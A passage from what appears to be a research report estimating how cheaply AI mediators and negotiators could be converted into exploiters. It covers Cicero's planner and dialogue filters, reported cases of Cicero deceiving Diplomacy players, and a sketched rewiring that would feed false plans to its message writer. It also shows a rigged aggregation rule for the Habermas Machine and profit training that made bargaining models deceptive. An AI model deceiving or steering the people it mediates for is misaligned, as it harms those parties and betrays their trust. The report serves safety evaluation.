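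Trying many prompts takes little computing. Twenty games of 25 turns each take about 500 model calls. García and colleagues measured roughly 150 kilojoules per game for their 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, so 20 games use less than one kilowatt-hour. Conversion mostly takes a person's time, to write the prompts and read the results.

### Cicero: a planner that speaks through a language model

An agent's goal can also be set entirely outside the language model. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero as the first AI agent to play Diplomacy at a human level. In this game, seven players control the early twentieth-century powers of Europe and compete for territory. They negotiate privately in pairs, then submit their moves at the same time. A player can rarely advance without help from others, but no promise is binding.

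Cicero's moves come from a planner, and a language model turns the plan into messages. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe the process in detail. The planner first forecasts how every player will move. It assumes that each player i maximises

Uᵢ = uᵢ − λ × D(πᵢ, τᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the player's expected reward and πᵢ is the player's strategy, the probability of each possible move. The strategy τᵢ is predicted by a model trained to imitate human games, and D measures how far the two strategies differ. The forecast stays close to what people usually do when λ is large, and moves toward whatever gives the player the highest expected reward as λ gets smaller. The planner then selects one move for Cicero.

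Next, Cicero chooses a move to suggest to the player it is writing to. It considers only moves that are reasonably likely, meaning at least a tenth as likely as the most likely move, both in the planner's forecast and according to a model of what people propose in such conversations. From this shortlist, Cicero already picks the move that is best for itself. The shortlist protects the ally because the forecast gives little weight to moves that would clearly hurt the player who makes them, so Cicero seldom suggests such moves.

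The dialogue model receives both moves, Cicero's own and the suggested one, and writes a message that fits them. It has 2.7 billion parameters and learned from 12.9 million messages in about 40,000 human games. Before training, another model labelled each message with the moves it seemed to refer to. Training on these labels taught the dialogue model to write messages that fit whatever moves it is given. To make the labels more reliable, the team trained the labelling model without the 5% of turns that showed the strongest signs of lying.

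Several filters then check each message:

- Sixteen classifiers look for nonsense, such as contradictions or references to the wrong territory. In the league games they rejected 53% of messages.
- A consistency check estimates how likely Cicero's planned move looks before and after the message. If the message makes the move look clearly less likely, the program discards it. This removed about 19% of messages in live play.
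- A value check predicts how the recipient would respond to each of eight draft messages and how well Cicero's planned move would then do. If the drafts differ enough, the program drops the worst three. It does so in roughly 15% of cases.
- Word lists block insults, and other simple rules block repetition and invented details about Cicero's personal life.

Making Cicero exploit its allies would require changing how the planner connects to the dialogue model. Suppose Cicero plays France, is allied with England, and plans to attack England through the English Channel. The dialogue model currently receives that plan, and the consistency check discards messages that make the attack look less likely, including a firm promise to stay out of the Channel. An adversary could instead give the dialogue model a false plan, in which the French fleet stays home, and set the consistency check to compare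 messages with the false plan.

The value check could remain almost as it is, because it already measures how well Cicero's real move would do against the recipient's predicted response. The program could try several false plans and use whichever leaves England most exposed. This would require changes to some code but not to the weights. The dialogue model was originally trained on 256 GPUs for 100,000 steps, and the adversary would benefit from that training without having to repeat it.

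Nobody has published such a version, so we can only guess whether it would work. The forecasts of how people respond come from human games, but people might stop believing Cicero after a few betrayals. Brown and colleagues discuss the danger in general terms, noting that an agent could learn to nudge people towards its own objective, and that the same technique might be used to teach someone a skill or to defraud them.

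### Cicero's results and the dispute over its honesty

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. Meta AI reports that Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. The organisers had not told the players that one of their opponents was a machine.

Meta said it had trained Cicero to be largely honest and helpful to the people it talked to, and that Cicero would never deliberately backstab an ally. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *AI Deception*, a survey of deceptive behaviour by AI systems, with examples from the game records. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to trick England. It promised to defend England if anyone entered the North Sea, then told Germany that England believed the promise and the attack could begin.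 In another game, after a technical fault had taken Cicero offline for ten minutes, it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

Cicero's design explains how both accounts can be partly true. The dialogue model writes messages based on the current plan, and the consistency check catches many, but not all, that conflict with it. On a set of messages labelled by the developers, it caught 65% of those that contradicted the plan. But the planner makes new plans as the conversation develops, and nothing in its objective rewards keeping an earlier promise. If attacking an ally now looks better, Cicero will plan to attack, and the ally won't care that an earlier promise matched the plan when Cicero made it. The value check also favours messages that don't reveal Cicero's intentions.

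*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens over 24 new games, each with two to four human players and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. The humans knew they would face a machine. They entered their intended moves before each round of talks, and marked their own lies and any messages they received that they thought were lies.

Wongkamjan and colleagues counted a broken commitment when a player agreed to a move in a message and then didn't make it. They counted a successful persuasion when a player made a suggested move that the player hadn't originally intended to make. A program extracted the moves from the messages.

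Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it was worse than the humans at persuasion. People adopted 10.9% of the moves Cicero tried to persuade them to make, compared with 21.1% of those suggested by other people. The program found broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to humans, compared with 1.5% of messages between humans and 1.2% of messages from humans to Cicero. Yet the players marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, twice the rate for messages from other people.

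Those rates are rough, because only about half of the broken commitments the program flagged were real. The program also can't distinguish a lie from a change of plan, and it misses betrayals of general promises, such as an offer of an alliance. Still, the study gives no sign that Cicero won by deceiving people more than they deceived each other.

Talking may not have contributed much to Cicero's victories. Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games in which copies of Cicero played each other. In each game, three of the copies could communicate, either in full sentences, in messages stripped down to moves, or only by sending random messages from old games. The best form of communication gained about 0.2 more territories than random messages, which is indistinguishable from zero, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Since copies of Cicero were hard to persuade, talking may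 matter more against people. But if messages contribute so little to the result, a version of Cicero that lied more might not win much more. The conversion would then be easy but yield only a small gain in the exploitation score.

### The Habermas Machine and its aggregation rule

Cicero was built to win, so changing it shows how a goal can be written into code but provides little evidence about mediators. The Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024), is fully a mediator. It helps a small group discussing a divisive question write a statement that as many members as possible can support.

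Each member first writes a private opinion. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts several possible group statements. For each member, a second model uses that member's opinion to predict how they would rank the drafts. A voting rule called the Schulze method then combines the predicted rankings into one. It compares the drafts in pairs, and a draft that would beat every other in a majority vote comes first. If no draft does, it uses the size of the majorities to decide. Members then rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms, and the machine uses these to produce revised statements. In the experiments, people preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

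The voting rule is the part that makes the machine fair. The drafting model supplies options and the second model predicts reactions, but neither determines whose reactions count. An invented example shows what a different rule could do. Five people discuss whether their town should close its high street to cars. Anna and Ben live nearby, Dan and Eve own shops there, and Chloe is somewhere in between. The machine has drafted four statements and predicts these rankings:

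| Member | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | close all week | close at weekends | close on Sundays | keep open |
| Ben | close all week | close at weekends | close on Sundays | keep open |
| Chloe | close at weekends | close on Sundays | close all week | keep open |
| Dan | keep open | close on Sundays | close at weekends | close all week |
| Eve | keep open | close on Sundays | close at weekends | close all week |

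Under the original rule, "close at weekends" wins. Chloe, Dan and Eve prefer it to closing all week, and Anna, Ben and Chloe prefer it to each of the other two options.

If the shop owners controlled the machine, the crudest change would be to count their rankings twice. "Keep open" would then beat every other statement by four votes to three, but three of the five members rank it last and would probably object. A subtler rule would find every statement that at least three members prefer to keeping the street open, then pick the one that Dan ranks highest. All three closure statements qualify, so the rule would pick Dan's favourite among them, "close on Sundays".

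The drafts and the predicted rankings are the same as before. Only the last step has changed, and it takes a few lines of code. If a first choice is worth three points, a second two, a third one and a fourth none, Dan and Eve each gain a point compared with the weekend closure, while Anna, Ben and Chloe each lose one. These gains and losses can be used to calculate an exploitation score, with the weekend closure as the stated fair outcome.

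A majority still prefers the Sunday closure to no closure, so the result might look like a compromise. In the published procedure, however, members rank several statements themselves. If the weekend closure were among them, it would beat the Sunday closure by three votes to two, and the manipulation would fail. To prevent this, the adversary would also have to control the shortlist, for example by showing only "close on Sundays" and "keep open". Members could then vote freely and still get the result the shop owners wanted. Their written criticisms might bring the weekend closure back, unless the program filtered the revised drafts in the same way.

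This conversion is hypothetical, and real groups could be harder to steer. The rule can only choose among the drafts it is given, and a drafting model trained to find common ground may produce few that favour one side. Errors in the predicted rankings also matter more under the new rule because it selects statements that only just win a majority, so one wrong prediction could turn a narrow acceptance into a rejection.

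The example suggests how to run the general-model comparison for such a system. The tester would give the changed rule to two machines, one using the mediator's trained prediction model and the other using a general model prompted for the same rankings. This would show whether the trained predictor steers groups better, and neither machine would need adversarial training.

### Knowing the other side's priorities without gaining from it

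In the high-street example, a program turns predictions into a choice. A language model given a new goal in its prompt must do this itself, over several rounds of offers, and the evidence suggests that it often doesn't. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B, a large reasoning model, negotiate a car sale. The contract had ten terms, including price, delivery date, warranty and interior, and each side had its own randomly drawn priorities. In some negotiations, the prompt also told the buyer, the seller or both which terms were critical, important or flexible for the other side.

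An informed negotiator should do better, because it can concede terms that matter little to itself but more to the other side, and ask for something valuable in return. The table shows the average results of 100 negotiations in each condition. A score of 0 is the point at which a side would walk away, and 1 is its ideal contract.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
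|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the information, the buyer's score rose by 0.069, which is too much to be chance, given standard errors of nearly 0.02 on each average. The seller's own score fell by 0.044, which is small enough to be chance. Information about the seller did almost nothing for the buyer.

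The models' written reasoning reflected what they had been told. Cosentino and colleagues compared the reasoning the model wrote before each offer with the other side's true priorities. By the middle of a negotiation, more than 70% of the informed buyers' beliefs about the seller's main priorities were correct. Informed sellers were slower to mention the buyer's priorities but still did much better than uninformed ones.

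They went wrong when they made offers. Sellers tended to move towards what they thought the buyer wanted. When either side made such a concession, it usually got little or nothing in return on its own priorities, and an informed seller did especially badly. The final price was much more closely related to the first price mentioned than to how much either side cared about price.

Cosentino and colleagues then tried a more demanding prompt. Before each offer, both agents had to name something to concede, something to demand in return, and a complete package. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the agreements were no more efficient. Among informed agents, the share of negotiations without a deal rose from 13% to 20%.

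This weakens the argument that a good mediator must be easy to turn into an exploiter. A mediator could predict a buyer's limits accurately, be told to take advantage of them, and still give the buyer a better deal. This also complicates one of the tests for a changed goal. If the exploitation score does not change after new instructions while predictions remain accurate, the model may have adopted the new goal but lack the skill to turn its knowledge into offers.

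The result is limited evidence of safety, though. The experiment used general models bargaining for themselves, so it didn't test a mediator before and after conversion. Both sides were also copies of the same model, and the scores could differ against another opponent. More importantly, an adversary can add the missing step in code. Cosentino and colleagues suggest that better bargaining may need an explicit search over sequences of offers, or training on whole negotiations. Training a model on the money it makes can indeed produce large gains.

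A simple search would work much like the altered voting rule. The program would use the mediator to predict which contracts the buyer would accept, then offer the one that is best for the seller. For the ten-term car contract, this would take little programming once the predictions exist. A tester who changes only the mediator's prompt could therefore find no exploitation in a system that an engineer could convert in a few days. To avoid this, the tester would have to test at least one version with such a search.

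Because the first price has a strong effect, telling the seller to open high may take even less effort. If this raises the exploitation score, the gain would not depend on knowledge of the buyer or on the model's training as a mediator, since a general model could follow the same instruction.

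## Training a bargaining model on its own profit

In the car-sale experiment, models that knew the other side's priorities mostly failed to profit from them, and the researchers suggested that training on whole negotiations might help. Miceli-Barone and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh trained Qwen3-8B, an open general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters, in this way, rewarding it for its own profit. They then measured how it did against an opponent without that training. Because they also published the computing cost, their study is the most complete before-and-after measurement available for estimating a conversion cost.

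### The bargaining game

A buyer and a seller haggle over cheap goods such as rice, soap or tinned tuna. In each round, both submit a price and a short message at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. If they don't trade within the round limit, which was four in training, neither gets anything.

A program draws new reservation prices for every negotiation. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's falls between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00, so a deal is always possible. Suppose the seller's is $1.50 and the buyer's is $2.50. In the first round, the buyer bids $1.60 and the seller asks $2.40, so they don't trade. In the second round, the buyer bids $2.20 and the seller asks $2.10, so they trade at $2.15.

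To compare goods with different prices, Miceli-Barone and colleagues express each deal as a position between the two limits:

p̂ = (p − v_S) / (v_B − v_S)

The position p̂ is 0 at the seller's limit and 1 at the buyer's. Here it is 0.65, so the seller takes 65% of the surplus. For a single deal, the exploitation score X is 2p̂ − 1, or 0.3 in this case.

Under the midpoint rule, the price can never be higher than the buyer's bid, so a deal above the buyer's limit happens only if the buyer bids more than its limit.

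Each side always knows its own reservation price. What it knows about the other's depends on the condition:

- Both sides know both prices.
- The seller knows both, and the buyer knows only the range from which the program drew the seller's price.
- The buyer knows both, and the seller knows only the range.
- Each side knows only the range for the other.

Before any training, five models negotiated deals in which the less-informed side took most of the surplus, the opposite of what game theory predicts. When both sides were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and only the seller knew both prices, the buyer took 70% of the surplus and the seller 29%. When only the buyer knew both, the seller took 68%. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.5-9B showed the same reversal, though less strongly in most cases. The less-informed side tended to start with an ambitious price, and the informed side conceded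 towards it.

### The reward and the paired evaluation

The reward was the trained side's own share of the surplus, so it did not depend on honesty or on how the other side fared. The program ranked the 16 attempts at each scenario and trained on the ranks, so that one unusually good deal could not dominate an update. A weak penalty discouraged large departures from the model's original behaviour.

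Miceli-Barone and colleagues tried two training methods. GRPO limits how far one update can move the model. Once the probability of a word has changed by more than about 20% in the rewarded direction, that word stops contributing to the update. CISPO, from the AI company MiniMax, instead caps the weight of each word, so every word keeps contributing. The researchers trained sellers in the condition where only the seller knew both prices, and buyers in the condition where only the buyer did. The opponent was always the original Qwen3-8B, which did not learn.

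The paired evaluation compared the trained model with the original in about 320 negotiations per condition, or 1,280 pairs in all. Both halves of a pair used the same reservation prices and the same untrained opponent. The researchers dropped a few trials in which a malformed offer produced a price more than five times the buyer's limit.

### What the trained sellers did to untrained buyers

In the sellers' training condition, CISPO raised the average price position by 0.472, to 1.025, so the average deal was slightly worse for the buyer than no deal. X within deals was 1.05. The buyer's average utility, as a share of the surplus, fell from 0.631 to −0.029. GRPO raised the average price position by 0.345 and cut the buyer's average utility by 0.509.

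The deal rate also fell, by 13.1 percentage points with GRPO and 27.8 with CISPO. The original and the CISPO-trained seller both reached a deal in 222 of the roughly 320 pairs, which implies that CISPO training lowered the deal rate from about 97% to about 70%.

The table shows how much the average utility of each side changed when a trained seller replaced the original one.

| Who knew both prices | Seller's change, GRPO | Buyer's change, GRPO | Seller's change, CISPO | Buyer's change, CISPO |
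|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides | +0.370 | −0.513 | +0.295 | −0.647 |
| Seller only (as in training) | +0.313 | −0.509 | +0.184 | −0.660 |
| Buyer only | −0.055 | −0.446 | −0.042 | −0.501 |
| Neither side | −0.102 | −0.468 | −0.284 | −0.514 |

Training raised the seller's profit only when the seller knew the buyer's limit. In the other two conditions, the trained sellers earned no more than the original, and in one case much less, while buyers still lost about half the surplus. The price in completed deals rose by a similar amount in all four conditions, between 0.33 and 0.49. The sellers apparently learned to ask for more regardless of what they knew, and when they didn't know the buyer's limit, they probably asked for too much and lost the deal.

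A mediator's estimates of what each party will accept could supply the missing information. A mediator converted into an adversarial negotiator might therefore make money in negotiations where an equally aggressive general model would drive buyers away. However, the experiment gave sellers the buyer's exact limit, and an estimate with errors would help less.

### Harm per unit of gain

The two training methods show why a model's own gain is a poor exploitation score. In the training condition, the CISPO seller gained 0.184 and the GRPO seller 0.313, so by that measure GRPO produced the more exploitative model. But buyers lost more to the CISPO seller. Dividing the buyer's loss by the seller's gain gives the harm per unit of gain:

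H = (buyer's loss) / (seller's gain)

H is about 3.6 for CISPO (0.660 / 0.184) and about 1.6 for GRPO (0.509 / 0.313). A seller that raised its prices without losing any deals would have an H of 1, because every cent it gained would come from the buyer. The excess over 1 comes from lost deals, where the buyer loses its share and the seller gains nothing.

These ratios are approximate, because the published figures do not quite fit together. The two sides' shares of a completed deal add up to 1 and a failed negotiation gives both zero, so their average utilities should add up to the deal rate. If L is the fall in the deal rate and G is the seller's gain, the buyer's loss must be G + L, and therefore

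H = 1 + L / G

This gives about 2.5 for CISPO and 1.4 for GRPO. Judging by the prices, the CISPO buyer's loss seems to be the figure that is too high. If the average position rose by 0.472 to 1.025, it started at 0.553, which would have left the untrained buyer with about 0.45 of each deal's surplus instead of 0.631. The ranking is more reliable than the ratios, because CISPO did more harm per unit of gain than GRPO on either calculation.

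H is also not meaningful when the gain is small or negative. With neither side informed, the CISPO seller lost 0.284 and the buyer lost 0.514, so their ratio means nothing. A tester should therefore report the gain, the loss and the deal rate, and use H only where the trained model gained.

The exploitation score, X, captures more of the harm than own gain does, but it doesn't show how much of a rise comes from the buyer's loss and how much from the seller's gain. In the training condition, the published changes imply that X rose by almost the same amount with CISPO (0.84) as with GRPO (0.82), although buyers lost more with CISPO and the seller earned more with GRPO. Someone who wanted money would therefore choose the GRPO seller, while someone who wanted to hurt the buyer would choose the CISPO seller.

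### Trained buyers, and one model in both roles

Training the buyer instead of the seller pushed prices down. When only the buyer knew both prices, the average position of the price fell by 0.454 with GRPO and 0.459 with CISPO, and the buyer's utility rose by 0.341 and 0.374, respectively. The two trained buyers got nearly identical prices, but the CISPO buyer closed more deals. This reverses the pattern among sellers, so CISPO is not always the more destructive method. Miceli-Barone and colleagues report the buyer's gain but not the seller's loss, so there is no H for buyer training.

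Training on ranks instead of raw profits accounted for up to a fifth of the fall in price. When the researchers trained buyers on raw profits, the fall shrank to 0.365 with GRPO and 0.399 with CISPO.

In a third set of runs, a single LoRA adapter (a small set of added weights) learned both roles by bargaining with itself in all four conditions. Playing the seller against the original buyer, with only the seller informed, it raised the price by about 0.09, much less than the specialised sellers did. When two copies of the jointly trained model met, prices mostly moved in the seller's favour instead of returning to an even split, and fewer deals closed. With CISPO and only the buyer informed, the two sides' combined utility fell from 0.900 to 0.831 of the surplus.

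### Did training make the model less honest?

GPT-5.2 rated the transcripts for honesty from 0 to 4, with access to both reservation prices. A 0 means an outright lie about one's own limit, a 2 means withholding information without misleading anyone, and a 4 means helping the other side even at one's own expense. The five untrained models scored about 1.0 to 1.3 when they were the better-informed side, so misleading claims were common before any profit training.

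Training lowered the scores further. Sellers' scores fell by 0.438 with GRPO and 0.716 with CISPO in the condition they were trained in, and by 0.738 and 0.847 when neither side was informed. Trained buyers' scores fell by about 0.35. Nobody had rewarded the models for deceiving, so Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that deception emerged from the pursuit of profit alone.

The paper's own example gives some reason to doubt that the honesty score cleanly separates dishonesty from greed. A buyer and a seller bargain over five kilograms of salt, with limits of $6.17 and $4.52. The original seller writes that it is happy to offer a fair price and asks for $5.50. After joint training with CISPO, the seller writes just as blandly that it is looking for "a fair price that benefits both parties", but it asks for $7.00, and the deal closes at $6.50. The judge gave the first seller 2 for honesty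 and the second 0. Calling $7.00 fair to a buyer who can pay at most $6.17 is arguably misleading, and the second-round message may have been worse. But the opening messages hardly differ apart from the price, so the judge may have marked the seller down for asking for more.

The untrained opponents' ratings support the same conclusion. Against the CISPO-trained seller, the original buyer's honesty score rose by 0.163 to 0.203, although its weights were unchanged. Against the GRPO seller, its credulity score, a similar scale for how readily it believed the other side, rose by 0.455. These shifts may not be errors, since a model can behave differently against a different opponent, but they show that a model's score can change by several tenths without any training of that model. The larger falls in the trained sellers' scores are harder to explain this way.

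One way to separate the two is to rate the messages with the prices removed. This would be easy in the environment from *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), because agents there submit binding offers separately from their written messages.

In contrast, a stricter test found no significant increase in lying after training that favoured a company's interest. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) puts models in customer-service roles where the company would profit by denying customers something they are owed, such as a refund. The model first answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed. A later denial counts as a lie only if the model got that answer right and an AI judge can quote the false statement word for word. Training on successful deceptions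 made lies more effective in ordinary conversations without the profit incentive, but did not clearly make lying more frequent when the incentive was present.

*Moloch's Bargain* (2025), however, supports the Edinburgh finding. Training language models to win over audiences in sales, elections and social media improved their performance slightly and sharply increased deception. The customer-service experiments used few training conversations and only light fine-tuning, which may explain their null result. They also concerned a yes-or-no entitlement, while a bargainer can mislead in many ways without stating a checkable falsehood. Profit training can probably make a model less honest, but how much less honest it becomes in bargaining is uncertain until someone scores its words separately from its prices.

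### What the training cost

Each full run used eight Nvidia GH200 processors for up to 24 hours (192 GPU-hours). Four updated the model while the other four generated practice negotiations. The six main runs (buyer, seller and joint training, each with GRPO and CISPO) and two runs without the ranks together used at most 1,536 of the project's roughly 3,000 GPU-hours. Most of the rest went to debugging runs that the researchers discarded. Some of that work was useful later, because the joint runs reused fixes that had made seller training more stable.

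Rental prices for the GH200 vary widely. Lambda's *AI cloud pricing* lists it at $2.29 an hour, and CoreWeave's *Cloud Pricing* at $6.50.

| Work | GPU-hours | At $2.29 an hour | At $6.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full run | 192 | $440 | $1,248 |
| All eight reported runs, at most | 1,536 | $3,517 | $9,984 |
| The whole project | about 3,000 | $6,870 | $19,500 |

Someone without a working recipe would pay more than the amount in the first row but probably less than the amount in the last, because they would need only one of the three kinds of model and none of the comparisons. These are list prices, and GPUs may not be available at them. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that on-demand capacity for every type of GPU had sold out early in the year, despite price rises.

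The project spent roughly another $2,000 on commercial models, some of it on GPT-5.2's honesty ratings. An adversary could skip the ratings, because calculating the reward doesn't require a judge. The published budget omits staff time, which could easily have cost more than the processors, because at either rental price the entire project's computing costs less than a few months of an engineer's salary.

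The study gives one point on the cost curve. Counting failed negotiations as zero, the CISPO seller's final score in its training condition was about 0.73 (a deal rate of 0.70 times an X of 1.05 within deals). This is above a threshold of 0.5, so 192 GPU-hours is an upper bound on C(0.5) for this model against this opponent. The starting score is less certain because the figures conflict. It was about 0.1 if the published prices are right and about −0.3 if the buyer's utility is right.

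The conversion could have needed far fewer than 192 GPU-hours. The researchers reported results for the saved copy of the model that did best on separate validation negotiations, and that copy may have come from well before the end of the run. They did not publish the number of training steps, so the number of practice negotiations is unknown. A later experiment with a 30-billion-parameter buyer has a fuller learning curve.

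### How far the result carries

The most striking result, an average price above the buyer's reservation price, depends on a buyer that bids more than it should. The Edinburgh prompt included the reservation price and told the buyer it could always buy elsewhere at that price, but didn't forbid it to go higher. Other tests do, such as *TERMS-Bench* (2026), where the buyer's prompt includes a hard rule against accepting any price above the reservation price.

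A rule in the prompt may not be enough to stop a model like Qwen3-8B from accepting a loss, since the researchers ran it with its step-by-step reasoning switched off to save computation. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts and told every agent to refuse deals that would lose it money. Two models without such reasoning often broke the rule, with one side accepting a loss in 36.2% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations and 20.0% of Qwen2.5-14B's. The seven reasoning models rarely or never did so, and the highest rate among them was 2.9%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two models without reasoning were also the oldest, so Liang and Xu can't say whether reasoning itself made the difference. Buyers in their game also had to estimate uncertain future sales, while the Edinburgh buyer only had to compare two numbers.

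A few lines of code could block any bid above the buyer's limit, but this would help the buyer little. Its average utility after CISPO training was −0.029, so a buyer that traded at exactly its limit every time would have done only 0.029 better. Nearly all of its loss was surplus that it used to win and no longer did. The seller would lose more from the block, because it would lose its most profitable deals. The seller knows the buyer's limit, so it might then learn to ask for slightly less and still take almost all the surplus. These results come from a single untrained opponent, and how much they depend on that choice is a larger question.

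The negotiations were also one-off, with no memory from one to the next. A real buyer could warn others or take its business elsewhere, which would make aggression less profitable for the seller. The measured gain is therefore most relevant to single sales between strangers.

It is also unclear what the training changed. The original model's prompt assigned it a role and a persona but did not tell it to maximise profit. The rice seller's prompt, for instance, describes someone who wants to keep prices competitive with supermarkets and make "a modest profit". A model that follows this description has no reason to take the whole surplus. The trained seller's higher prices may therefore reflect a new goal, a new skill or both, and the study included no untrained seller that was told to get as much as possible. If such a seller had scored 0.6, a sentence in the prompt would have achieved most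 of what the 192 GPU-hours of training did.

Qwen3-8B had no training as a mediator, so the experiment covers only the general-model side of the comparison. The GPU time to cover the other side, using a mediator of the same size whose weights are already available, would cost between $440 and $1,250 at the same rental prices.

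## A learning curve for a more aggressive buyer

The Edinburgh study did not test an untrained seller told to get as much as possible, or show how its sellers improved during training. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) did both for a buyer in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Their buyer was Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, an open general-purpose model with 30 billion parameters, which they told to pay as little as possible both before and after training.

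### The game and its reward

The buyer and the seller negotiate over one product from a set of 930 real Amazon listings. The buyer's reservation price is its budget and the seller's is its cost, and neither knows the other's. They take turns for up to six rounds. Each message contains private reasoning, a short text for the other side, and a formal move such as an offer, an acceptance or an exit. The seller is an untrained copy of the same model. A program intercepts any move that would take the seller below its cost, so the buyer can't profit from such mistakes.

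For a deal at price P, with budget B and cost C, the buyer's reward is

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

When a mutually beneficial deal is possible, R is the buyer's share of the surplus, and the exploitation score X for that deal is 2R − 1. For example, one product is a cologne that costs the seller $23.24, and the buyer's budget is $56, so the surplus is $32.76. At a price of $30, the buyer gets $26 of that surplus, and R is 26 / 32.76, or 0.79.

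A negotiation without a deal earns 0. For some products the seller's cost is higher than the buyer's budget, so any deal earns a negative reward and the buyer does best to walk away. If the buyer offers more than its budget even once, or breaks the message format, the negotiation ends with a reward of −1, whereas the best possible deal earns 1.

### How much practice the buyer had

The buyer learned without any human demonstrations. In each iteration, it negotiated eight times for each of 64 products, and GRPO then adjusted its weights. That made 512 negotiations per iteration and 30,720 over 60 iterations. Liu and colleagues used 802 products for training and kept the other 128 for testing, so the buyer practised on each training product about 38 times.

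*The Stackelberg Speaker* (2025) used a different method and far fewer negotiations to improve a buyer for the same set of products. It took 3,000 training examples from 800 recorded negotiations between two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and counted an example as a success if the seller lowered its price or accepted the buyer's bid. Training a separate module, called a refiner, on these examples improved the buyer's results, but the setup is too different to show how much 800 negotiations would have improved Liu and colleagues' buyer.

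### Four phases of learning

The untrained buyer usually opened with an offer close to its budget. Over the first 12 iterations it learned to open much lower, and its share of the surplus rose.

Between iterations 12 and 20, the buyer's opening offers became so low that sellers kept refusing. Negotiations dragged on, and the deal rate fell to its lowest point in the run. The reward stopped rising because the many negotiations that earned nothing offset the few very good deals.

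From iteration 20 to 30, the buyer made slightly higher opening offers and closed more deals, so the reward began to rise again. In the last 30 iterations, its opening offers fell again, but this time the deal rate stayed at about 90%. Liu and colleagues call this last phase advanced persuasion.

A tester who stopped at iteration 15 would have run 7,680 negotiations, a quarter of the total. The buyer would look greedier but bad at closing deals, and the tester might conclude that more training was pointless. An automatic rule that stops after five iterations without improvement could easily make the same mistake, since the plateau lasted about eight. Doubling the amount of training, the check recommended for harmful fine-tuning, would help here because it would take the run to iteration 30, when the reward was rising again.

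The delay can be longer. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a seller that could send seven messages in total to three buyers. For the first 12 steps it mainly learned not to sell below cost, and for the next 18 it learned to close more deals. Its profit per deal, as a share of the gap between its cost and the list price, was still about 0.07 at step 27 but had reached 0.68 by step 72. A test that ended at step 27 would have shown a seller that closed more deals than before but made little profit on them.

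### Results against familiar and unfamiliar sellers

Liu and colleagues tested the buyer on the 128 products it had not seen, first against the seller from training. They then changed that seller's instructions to make it beg, insult and threaten the buyer, or refuse almost every offer. Finally, they replaced the seller with GPT-5.4 set to high reasoning, which the buyer had never faced. The table shows average rewards, with GPT-5.4 as a buyer for comparison.

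| Seller | Untrained buyer | Trained buyer | GPT-5.4 as buyer | Trained buyer's deal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, neutral | 0.013 | 0.766 | 0.402 | 92% |
| Qwen3-30B, begging | −0.017 | 0.695 | 0.380 | 77% |
| Qwen3-30B, insulting | −0.158 | 0.499 | 0.227 | 73% |
| Qwen3-30B, unyielding | −0.369 | 0.117 | 0.026 | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.274 | 0.408 | 0.182 | 75% |

The trained buyer did better than GPT-5.4 as a buyer against every seller, including when GPT-5.4 was the seller. But GPT-5.4 had only a prompt, so this doesn't show how well it could do after similar training. The size of the advantage against the hostile sellers is also uncertain. The table uses the detailed results, but in a shorter summary table GPT-5.4 earns only 0.126 against the insulting seller and −0.001 against the unyielding one. The summary figures support the claim that the trained buyer's share of the surplus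 was more than eight times GPT-5.4's against the unyielding seller, but it was about four times with the detailed figures.

The results against the GPT-5.4 seller contain another inconsistency. Liu and colleagues define the surplus share as an average over completed deals. The trained buyer's share was 0.408 and it closed 75% of its negotiations, so its average reward should have been about 0.306, but the published reward is also 0.408.

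The most likely explanation is that this table averages the share over all negotiations and counts failed ones as zero. If so, the reward should equal the share minus the rate of budget violations. This holds to within 0.001 for GPT-5.4 without reasoning and for both versions of DeepSeek-V3.1, which played the buyer in the same test.

If so, the trained buyer took about 54% of the surplus in the deals it closed (0.408 / 0.75), and its overall exploitation score was about 0.07. If the stated definition is right, it took 41%, and the seller still took more of the surplus in the average deal. Either way, the training helped the buyer a lot, but it's unclear whether the buyer came out ahead of GPT-5.4. Against the neutral Qwen seller, where the figures do fit the stated definition, the buyer's overall exploitation score rose from about −0.38 to 0.62.

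### Exploitation and repair

Part of the improvement came from the buyer learning to stay within its budget. Before training, it offered more than its budget in 10% of its negotiations with the neutral seller, 32% of those with GPT-5.4 and 37% of those with the unyielding seller. After training, it did so in about 1% of negotiations with the unyielding seller and almost never with the others. A buyer that stays within its budget is also more useful to an honest customer, so this part of the gain shouldn't count as exploitation.

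The published averages allow a rough division of the rise in reward. The calculation for GPT-5.4 assumes that the share averages over all negotiations.

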